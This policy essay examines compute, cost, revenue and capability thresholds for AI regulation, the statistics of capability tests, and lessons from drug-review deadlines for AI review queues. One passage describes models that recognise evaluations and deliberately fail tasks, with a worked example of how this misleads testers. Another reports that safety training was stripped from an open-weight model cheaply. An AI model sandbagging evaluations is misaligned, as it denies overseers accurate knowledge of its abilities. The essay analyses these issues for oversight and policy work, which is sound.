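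Advice on which compute to count has also changed. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main training run. Later refinement usually took about 1% as much compute, though it could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly adjusts the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They also found that the link between the main training run and capability had weakened, and said their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

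These developments weaken a threshold meant to catch every dangerous model more than they weaken one meant to identify the leading models. Better methods help companies with few chips, but they also help those with the most chips, which can use the compute they save to build more capable models.

### SB 1047 and the cost of training

California's S.B. 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The cost test would have given start-ups and universities some protection. By Heim and Koessler's figures, it was also the harder test to meet, because $100 million would have paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

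A fixed dollar threshold becomes more lenient as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.1 years. If that continued, $100 million would pay for about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP a little over four years later. Models with a given ability would fall below a dollar threshold sooner than they would fall below a compute threshold, because better methods reduce the computation needed and better chips reduce its price. The bill would also have raised the dollar figure with inflation, making the threshold slightly more lenient.

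Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains that the bill would also have required data centres to check the identity of any customer buying enough computation to train a covered model. A developer that split its training among several providers might never have bought that much from any one of them.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that ignoring smaller, specialised models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

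The first argument has some support. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as protein-structure predictors, generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But this is a reason to cover smaller models as well as large ones. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure as SB 1047. The two bills differ more in what they require. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, which is easier to justify when the threshold is crude.

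### Regulating the company

A law could instead apply to companies above a certain size and cover all their capable models. One reason is that harm can also come from weak security, poor decisions or a model that is never released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors examine a developer as a whole. A company-wide duty would also prevent some evasion, because if a company distilled its best model into a smaller one, the smaller one would still be covered.

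Choosing a measure of a developer's size is difficult. Revenue is easy to audit, but a developer's models can become dangerous long before they earn much. A laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on training and has nothing on sale would escape California's heavier duties and the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, which require both revenue and spending. Anthropic's June framework would cover that laboratory if it had a model above the compute threshold, because either revenue or spending is enough. Revenue is an especially poor measure for open-weight developers, since they give away models that other companies may use to make money.

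A research-spending threshold would cover a laboratory with nothing to sell, but it would also cover a carmaker that spends heavily on self-driving software. Adding a compute threshold solves that problem. The law could keep the advantages of a company-wide duty by covering all of a company's capable general-purpose models once it has one model above the compute threshold.

| Test, if used alone | What it could miss | What it could cover needlessly |
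|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B in early 2025 | OpenAI's video generator Sora; the original GPT-4, now far behind the best models |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Nearly every model on Epoch's 2025 list, including GPT-4.5 | Hundreds of ordinary models by 2030 |
| More than a tenth of the largest model's compute | A dangerous model, once a rival trains a much bigger one | The largest models in a year when none is dangerous |
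| Training cost above $100 million | An equally capable model trained later on cheaper chips | An expensive training run that produced a poor model |
| Revenue above $500 million | A rich laboratory with nothing on sale | A harmless model from a large software company |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | A small developer with an efficient open-weight model | A carmaker working on self-driving |

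DeepSeek is the hardest case for all of these thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues counted DeepSeek's R1 and QwQ-32B among the frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, whose main training run used about a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Excluding earlier research, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, far below the spending threshold in S.B. 1047. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, so by the formula it would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold.

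A much lower compute threshold would catch such models, but it would also cover many harmless ones. The European Commission's power to designate a smaller model is more targeted, but officials have to notice the model first. If they learn of it only from its public release, people may already have downloaded the weights. Officials could act earlier if developers had to notify the government of models above a low compute threshold, with testing compulsory only for those that look unusually capable.

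## Measuring whether a model crosses a capability threshold

Lawmakers can avoid the circularity of a capability threshold by starting with a cheap measurement and requiring an expensive one only if the result is high. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) rank three indicators from least to most costly and accurate: training compute, benchmark scores, and tests for specific dangerous abilities. A developer might run a short set of automated benchmarks on every model above a low compute threshold. Only models with high scores would need the full test, which could take biologists or security experts weeks.

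The initial screening should err towards false alarms, because the full test can correct them, but a model the screening misses gets no further check. General benchmarks could miss a dangerous specialised model, so Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would bring a model into scope. They also raise the possibility of letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions. This would make false alarms less burdensome, but it could also allow favouritism.

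### Absolute and relative thresholds

A model crosses an absolute threshold when it can do a dangerous task, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. A relative threshold compares models with each other, here by capability instead of compute. For example, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

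A relative threshold keeps up with progress without anyone having to agree on a list of dangers. But the number of models it covers depends on how fast models are improving. If benchmark scores stopped rising, very few models would qualify, however dangerous the existing ones were.

A capability threshold can also require finer measurements than testers can make. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed measuring a model by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because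 models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but METR still concluded that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best.

Some companies also consider rivals' practices when deciding how much protection a model needs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found clauses allowing this in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Under Anthropic's, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones. If several companies follow this reasoning, they may all lower their safeguards to match those of the least careful company.

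Relative thresholds are better suited to deciding which models to test first. Restrictions on release should be based on absolute thresholds, since a model doesn't become safer when a rival overtakes it. Officials would still need to revisit an absolute threshold as attackers and defences change. Ten of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on monitoring such outside changes.

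### Turning a threshold into a test

Suppose a law covers models that would substantially help a small criminal group shut down a hospital's computers. Testers can't measure that directly, so they begin with a threat model, an account of who would attack, how, and what currently stops them. For example, the group might be able to use existing hacking tools but not find new flaws in software. Stelling and colleagues found only one published threat model this specific in the 12 frameworks, xAI's five-step account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon.

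The testers then turn the difficult steps into tasks, such as finding an unknown flaw in hospital software and moving between machines without setting off an alarm. Puzzles with known answers are easier to score, but they leave out the defenders who would watch a real network.

A human baseline shows what a score means. If half of ordinary programmers can do a task in an afternoon, a model that does it adds little to the danger. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and records how long they take, but these times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors as large as the differences between individual people would move models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a reported horizon of 10 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

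Testers can also measure how much the model helps a person. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. This kind of test is closer to the hospital threat model, which is about what criminals gain. But METR's pilot covered only one task, and each participant needed a full working day.

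The testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. They give it suitable tools, good instructions and enough time, because an attacker would. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a flaw on each independent attempt, its chance of finding one in 20 attempts is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A tester who allows one attempt and a tester who allows 20 could report very different results for the same model. The standard should state the tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and base them on what the attacker in the threat model could use. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining how it brings out a model's abilities, but gave five of the 12 companies zero.

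The pass mark also depends on the threat. A 10% success rate may be enough for criminals who can try again, whereas an AI agent that must stay undetected for a week needs to be reliable at every step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testing against a strict pass mark takes many more tasks. To support a claim of at least 99% success with 95% confidence, a model would have to solve about 300 tasks without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to a rule that fewer than 1% of attacks may get past a model's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a numerical limit of that kind. Even 300 failed attacks would be little evidence that the safeguards could stop an attacker with a better method.

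Finally, the threshold needs a safety margin, so that testers notice an ability before it becomes dangerous. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly 3.2-fold in six months. If a 30-hour time horizon is dangerous and testers return every six months, the warning level should be a little over nine hours. This is only a rough guide, because multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks and found that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

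### What a score of 46 out of 100 means

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on cyberattack tasks, and a model solves 46 out of 100. Those 100 tasks are a sample of all the tasks that testers could have set, so another sample would probably give a different score. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

0.46 ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100) = 0.46 ± 0.098

The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 56%, so the result doesn't show whether the model is above or below the threshold. If its true rate were exactly 50%, it would score below 50% about 46% of the time.

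More tasks would help, but slowly:

| Tasks | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 36.2% to 55.8% |
| 400 | 184 | 41.1% to 50.9% |
| 600 | 276 | 42.0% to 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 460 | 42.9% to 49.1% |

It takes about 600 tasks for the top of the interval to fall just below 50%. If each task takes an expert 20 hours and three experts attempt it, human baselines for the 500 extra tasks would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. The tasks must also differ from each other. If the original 100 were 20 groups of five near-copies, and the model nearly always solved or failed all five in a group, the interval would be about 24% to 68%.

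The law could set a lower trigger by requiring a full review unless the whole confidence interval for a model's score is below 50%. With 100 tasks, a model would then avoid review only by solving 40 or fewer, so a score of 46 would lead to a review. If the law instead required review only when the whole interval was above 50%, a model would be reviewed only if it solved at least 60. Shifting the burden of proof therefore moves the practical threshold from 41 to 60, even though the test and the official 50% threshold stay the same.

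Under the stricter rule, a model with a true success rate of 50% would avoid review only about 3% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 40% would be reviewed almost half the time. Reviewing the weaker model that often is reasonable if the consequence is more testing, but much harder to justify if the consequence is a ban.

### How reliable the tests are

METR's measurements show how hard it is to apply a numerical threshold to the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set the threshold at eight hours, METR's tests could not have settled whether Opus 4.6 was above it, or whether the earlier Opus 4.5 was below it.

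Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the models could already do nearly all the tasks in METR's set. Only a few long tasks could still separate one strong model from another, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. In January METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of long ones from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals, but the new set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

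When so few tasks matter, the results also depend on how analysts process them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. *How to game the METR plot* gives another example. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes, although the model solved nearly 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours. It solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the curve METR fitted to all the results. With a one-hour threshold, the choice of curve could have decided whether the law covered the model.

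The general trend is more reliable than these individual scores. ErnestScribbler varied the analysis in several ways and found that the estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This helps a legislator plan for the next few years, but is less useful to an official deciding about one model.

In November METR reported results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The report's full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Much of the difficulty is in measuring work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon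 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. A company facing a ban would have good reason to dispute such ratings, even if they are fair.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee good performance at work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its general capability index. A threshold based on that index could therefore cover a model well before it can replace a researcher. The index is a reasonable way to decide which models need further testing, but a poor basis for refusing release.

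The opposite problem is that testers may underestimate a model that recognises when it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues found models increasingly do. Suppose a model could solve 55% of the tasks but recognises a fifth of those as tests and deliberately fails them. It would score 44%, and with 1,000 tasks the interval would be about 41% to 47%, which looks like strong evidence that the model is below a 50% threshold. Adding tasks reduces random error but can't correct for a model that hides its ability. Testers need realistic tasks, and access to the model's written reasoning would help them look for signs of deliberate failure, if the model writes its intentions down.

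Outside testers also depend on the developer for much of their evidence. To assess Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few of its own tests. It relied mainly on earlier research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, together with more information from Anthropic. METR may well be right, but a regulator that refused approval on the basis of one task and the developer's own information would find that decision hard to defend in court.

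### How companies define their thresholds

State disclosure laws require companies to follow their own safety frameworks, so the thresholds in those frameworks matter legally. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scoring involved some judgement, and it covered only written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests.

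Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Such a company can claim that its model is below the threshold after almost any test result, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a better template. It is met when a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. This is difficult to measure, but a rough estimate can still be useful if it is far enough from the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3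 times. The two measures aren't identical, but even the top of that interval is well short of a fivefold speed-up. The same estimate couldn't show whether a twofold threshold had been crossed, because the interval includes values above and below two.

### When an updated model needs a new review

A test result applies to a particular version of a model with particular tools and safeguards. METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. Developers can change a model a great deal in that time. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check that customers get the version that was tested, and a favourable finding to lapse when its assumptions stop being true.

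Nobody has agreed on how large a change to a model should trigger a new review. The EU's code of practice has criteria for treating one model as "similarly safe" to another, and Brundage and colleagues expect other rules to need similar criteria. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had the most complete retesting rule among the companies, based on both elapsed time and added computation. South Korea's Naver promised to retest every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on how often they would retest.

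A full review of every update would swamp the testers, so it makes sense to match the new test to the change:

| Change | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Bug fix or cheaper running, with no measured change in ability | Notice and a short automated check |
| New tools, more computation at run time, or several copies working together | Repeat the capability tests that the change could affect |
| Different or weaker safeguards | Repeat the safeguard tests |
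| Further training that substantially raises ability | Full review |
| Release of the weights | Full review, including tests with the safeguards removed |

The last row reflects how easily users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Evaluators can learn very little about the altered version by testing the original model's safeguards.

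Small updates can also add up. Five updates that each add four percentage points could raise a model's success rate from 30% to 50%, yet a 100-task test would be unlikely to detect any one of them. Testers should compare each update with the last version that went through a full review, rather than the previous one. They also need a way to notice changes that the developer doesn't report. Brundage and colleagues point to early software that regularly queries a model and checks for changes in its "fingerprint", the typical pattern of its answers.

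### Secret and published tests

Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, even by accident. Secret tests avoid this problem only while they stay secret. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on the test material without the auditor's consent. Testers can also plant distinctive "canary" data among the questions and later check whether a model has learned it. Another reason to keep biological weapons tests secret is that the questions and answers may themselves be useful to a terrorist.

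But outsiders can't check a secret test, such as the US government's classified cyber benchmark. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could re-examine METR's estimates only because METR publishes data from its tests. By contrast, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could state its conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but outsiders can't check its reasoning, even though METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

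A testing law can allow the questions to stay secret and require almost everything else to be published: the threat model, the scoring method, the pass mark, the computing budget and some sample tasks. The tester would register the method and pass mark before seeing any results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, so that nobody could adjust them to suit a particular company. A developer that disputed a result could ask a second qualified tester to repeat the test with the secret questions, or have a judge examine the questions in private.

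Testers could publish old questions when they replace them, which would let outsiders judge whether past tests were any good. But the new questions would need new human baselines. If three experts each spend 20 hours on every question, 100 questions would take 6,000 hours of expert work. A government that wants new secret tests every year therefore has to pay for them long before a developer submits a model.

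## Statistical studies of fixed review deadlines

A testing law has to specify how long reviewers may take after a developer submits a model. Drug regulators have worked under fixed deadlines for decades, so researchers can compare drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other approved drugs. The studies give strong evidence that deadlines affect when officials decide, but researchers still disagree about whether decisions made shortly before a deadline are worse.

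### The parts of a deadline

A review period can start when a company applies or when the regulator accepts the application as complete. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether a new-drug application is fit to review, and for most novel drugs its ten-month review period now starts only after that, so the company waits about a year. Under an AI law with a 30-day review deadline, a company could also wait longer than 30 days if the period started only when officials accepted its application.

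Some deadlines also pause while the company answers the regulator's questions. The European Medicines Agency, for example, has 210 days to assess a drug, not counting these pauses. Pausing is fair when the company is slow, but it lets officials delay a decision by asking another question, so a law that allows pauses should cap them.

Extensions work best when they require a reason. If a drug company sends the FDA major new data partway through a review, the agency can take three more months. In the US, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can then make a "second request" for documents, which keeps the merger on hold until 30 days after the companies comply. Companies sometimes withdraw their notice and file it again, giving officials another 30 days, because this is quicker than answering a second request. An AI developer might also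 withdraw and refile if one test were unfinished.

US law uses both of the main deadline defaults, permission and continued prohibition:

| Review | Basic period | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Large merger | 30 days | The companies may merge, though the government can still sue |
| Clinical trial of a new drug | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Sale of a new drug | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | The company still can't sell it |
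| New chemical, before 2016 | 90 days | The company could start making it |
| New chemical, since 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company has to keep waiting |

A drug trial can begin if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, but a drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it. A trial exposes a limited number of people, whose doctors watch them closely, and the FDA can halt it at any time, while sale exposes the wider public. An AI law could similarly allow a limited release to selected partners if the regulator doesn't object within 30 days, but require a decision before general release.

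Before 2016, a company could make a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency let 90 days pass without acting. Congress reversed that default in 2016, and the agency must now make a finding about the chemical's risk before production starts. If it misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still can't go ahead. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency usually missed the 90-day limit, partly because of poor workforce planning. The reform stopped unreviewed chemicals from reaching the market, but manufacturers now have to wait when the agency is short of staff. The refunds also take money from an office that already can't hire enough people.

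A group can support review deadlines but oppose automatic release when the regulator misses them. When Congress considered a law to speed up reviews of sunscreen ingredients, the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, backed deadlines for the FDA but opposed letting ingredients freely onto the market if the agency missed them, according to The Rose Sheet's *EWG Seeks Realistic FDA Review Deadlines In Sunscreen Innovation Act*.

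### How deadlines changed drug approval

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) argue in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that a deadline needs a penalty for missing it. The FDA's 180-day limit, set in 1962, had no such penalty, and by the early 1990s approval took about two years.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews and spend the money on staff. In return, the agency agreed to decide on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within 12 months, later shortened to ten. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law requires the FDA to meet these targets. But the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed them.

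Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 by 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the decline to the user fee laws and say much of the effect came in the first five years.

Deadlines also changed when approvals happened. Carpenter and colleagues used the approval dates of 1,034 drugs to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of review if it hadn't already done so. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen by a factor of nearly 12. Before the deadlines, the approval rate in the sixth month had been unusually low. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the 12th month under the original deadline and in the tenth after Congress shortened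 it. It is hard to explain this exact two-month shift by anything except the deadline.

### Whether last-minute approvals are less safe

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials disputed the finding.

Carpenter's 2012 follow-up covered a longer period, using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The last-minute drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts. These estimates adjust for the disease a drug treats, the drug's novelty and the company's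 experience. Withdrawals are rare, so the figures are imprecise. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from rushing the late stages of a review, when officials consult outside advisers and settle the wording of warnings. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications. Drugs reviewed under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed earlier. This may matter because *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, found that committee votes strongly correlate with FDA decisions. In an AI review, the comparable late work would be deciding which safeguards to require and whom to warn.

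In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded that the 2012 data contained "several clear errors" and left out obvious alternative explanations. With clean data, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and again found no link between review timing and either outcome. Priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely as others to get a new boxed warning, which suggests that novelty matters more than review timing. But the database contained only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also worked for the FDA, whose decisions they were checking, though this gave them better records than outsiders had.

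Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) analysed more events in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. They followed 222 drugs and biological medicines for a median of almost 12 years and counted 123 withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications in total. These events were 1.9 times as frequent for products approved near a deadline as for the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

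These problems were also less than half as frequent when the review took under 200 days, so a fast review isn't necessarily a careless one. The FDA may approve the easy drugs early and take until the deadline to approve the hard ones. Last-minute approvals would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. Statistical controls can remove some of this effect, but they can't account for everything that made a reviewer hesitate.

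Officials also seem to rush when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of drug approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, about two and a half times the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. The regulators have different formal targets, so those targets can't explain the shared December peak.

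Drugs approved during these surges had more reported adverse effects, especially when the regulator had approved few drugs earlier in the year and many in December. By the study's measures, the December drugs were no more complex than others, and US companies had not timed their applications to get a December decision. Removing the deadline from an AI law would therefore probably not remove the rush, because officials would still want to finish pending reviews before a holiday.

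Together, the studies make it likely that last-minute approvals carry some extra risk. The increase of about 90% that Downing and colleagues found is more plausible than a sevenfold increase, and part of it is probably due to harder cases.

### What patients gained from faster reviews

A deadline can be worthwhile even if it makes some decisions worse, because patients get useful drugs earlier. In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang found no association between the length of a drug's review and its number of serious adverse events among drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002, after allowing for novelty and other factors. Drugs that reached the United States sooner after their launch abroad had more such events, probably because US regulators had learned less from foreign patients.

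Grabowski and Wang explain that the 1992 law's deadline gave reviewers less time, but its fees paid for more reviewers. Staff at the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. An AI law that copied the deadline without the funding would have only the harmful effect of reducing reviewers' time.

Another study did link shorter drug reviews to more hospitalisations and deaths. The US health agency AHRQ, which described the study in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, added that this risk must be weighed against a drug's benefits.

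Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared the years of life saved and lost under the fee laws. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years. Their "extreme upper bound" for the loss was about 56,000 years, which they calculated by attributing every safety withdrawal to the laws and assuming that nobody had benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

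That bound is much less extreme than it sounds, because the harm estimates came from voluntary reports to the FDA, which miss most cases. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that one painkiller, Vioxx, caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these were fatal, as they assumed, Vioxx killed at least 38,000 people. If each death took away only two years of life, Vioxx alone would exceed the bound. Nobody can show that a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, but a single bad approval can cancel years of benefit from good ones. This problem would be worse for AI if most of the expected harm comes from rare catastrophes.

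### What carries over to AI

The finding about timing is the safest to apply. If an AI law sets a 30-day deadline with a penalty for missing it, many decisions will probably come in the last few days. Congress could require the testing office to publish the date it finished each review, so outsiders could check whether decisions made close to the deadline turn out worse.

The drug studies can't show what automatic release would do, because a new drug stays off the market when the FDA is late. An FDA reviewer who isn't ready can miss the target in one case out of ten, or send the application back with a list of defects. Under automatic release, which OpenAI wants, an unsure official would have to object before the deadline or allow the model's release. Some officials might object hastily to protect themselves, and others might let the deadline pass because they would never have to sign an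 approval.

The studies also provide little evidence about excessive caution. Carpenter and colleagues left out drugs that the FDA did not approve. Cohen and colleagues had no data on benefits to patients. They estimated that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but said that rushing could still improve welfare overall if regulators were otherwise too cautious.

Repeating this research on AI would take years. Downing and colleagues found that half of the drugs with a safety event had their first one more than 4.2 years after approval, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then. Some AI harms, such as cyberattacks, should appear much sooner. But even with 75 covered models a year, matching the 219 drugs in the internal FDA database would take almost three years, and those 219 were too few to settle the question. The models and tests would also keep changing.

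### How a backlog grows

Suppose developers submit ten covered models every 49 days, or about 75 a year. This is slightly more than the 70 or so a year in Epoch's middle forecast for 2027 to 2030. The government has three testing teams, each of which spends 30 days on one model at a time. In 49 days the teams can finish:

3 × 49 ÷ 30 = 4.9 reviews

If the law allows release after 30 days, at least 51% of models are released without a finished review. The true share would be higher unless a team were free whenever a model arrived. If all ten models arrived on the same day, the teams would finish three, the other seven would be released on day 30, and the testers would be idle until the next batch.

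If the law instead prohibits release until officials decide, no model escapes review, but the queue keeps growing. After a year:

- Developers have submitted 365 × 10 ÷ 49 ≈ 74.5 models.
- The teams have finished 3 × 365 ÷ 30 = 36.5 reviews.
- The backlog is therefore about 38 models.

The three teams together finish one review every ten days, so clearing 38 models would take about 380 days. A developer joining the queue then would wait over a year for a 30-day review, and its model would probably be outdated before anyone tested it.

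Neither default fixes a shortage of testers. Prohibition would probably create more pressure to fund the office, because delays would hurt developers, who have better lobbyists than the general public. The same lobbyists could press for careless approvals.

### Ways to shorten the queue

In this example, ten reviews of 30 days each require 300 team-days in every 49-day period, but three teams can supply only 147.

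| Change | Team-days needed | Team-days available | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 147 | Falls behind quickly |
| Seven teams | 300 | 343 | Keeps up, with little to spare |
| Ten teams | 300 | 490 | Can handle ten models at once |
| Five-day check for six of the ten models | 150 | 147 | Almost keeps up |
| The same check, with four teams | 150 | 196 | Keeps up |
| One 30-day extension | 300 | 147 | Still falls behind |
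| Riskiest models first | 300 | 147 | Still falls behind, but misses fewer dangerous models |

Hiring more staff works much better before a backlog forms. If the office waited a year and then grew from three teams to seven, it would take about three and a half years to clear the 38 waiting models. With ten teams, it would take under ten months. Congress should therefore pay for enough testers before mandatory testing begins.

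Shortening repeat reviews saves almost as much time as doubling the staff. Many releases are updates. If six of the ten qualified for a five-day check, the total work would fall by half. The five-day check would have to catch small updates that add up to a large change.

A single extension helps with temporary crowding. When all ten models arrive on the same day, an extra 30 days lets the teams test some of the seven that would otherwise be released untested. It also gives a reviewer an alternative to a rushed decision on the last day. But it adds no capacity, so in the long run at least 51% of models would still be released without review.

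Cohen and colleagues suggest two other ways to reduce rushed approvals. A regulator could spread its decisions more evenly over the year, or it could put some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for another review before final approval. An AI regulator could spread out its decisions by having developers book testing slots a month or two ahead. A holding tank would add work when the testers are busiest, so it suits only models with worrying or ambiguous results.

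The best order for reviews depends on what happens to models that have not been reviewed by the deadline. If they are released automatically, testers should review the riskiest models first. If testers could review only about half of the models in time and chose them at random, a dangerous model would have a 49% chance of review. If a quick screening test placed 90% of dangerous models in the half they reviewed, that chance would rise to 90% without any new staff.

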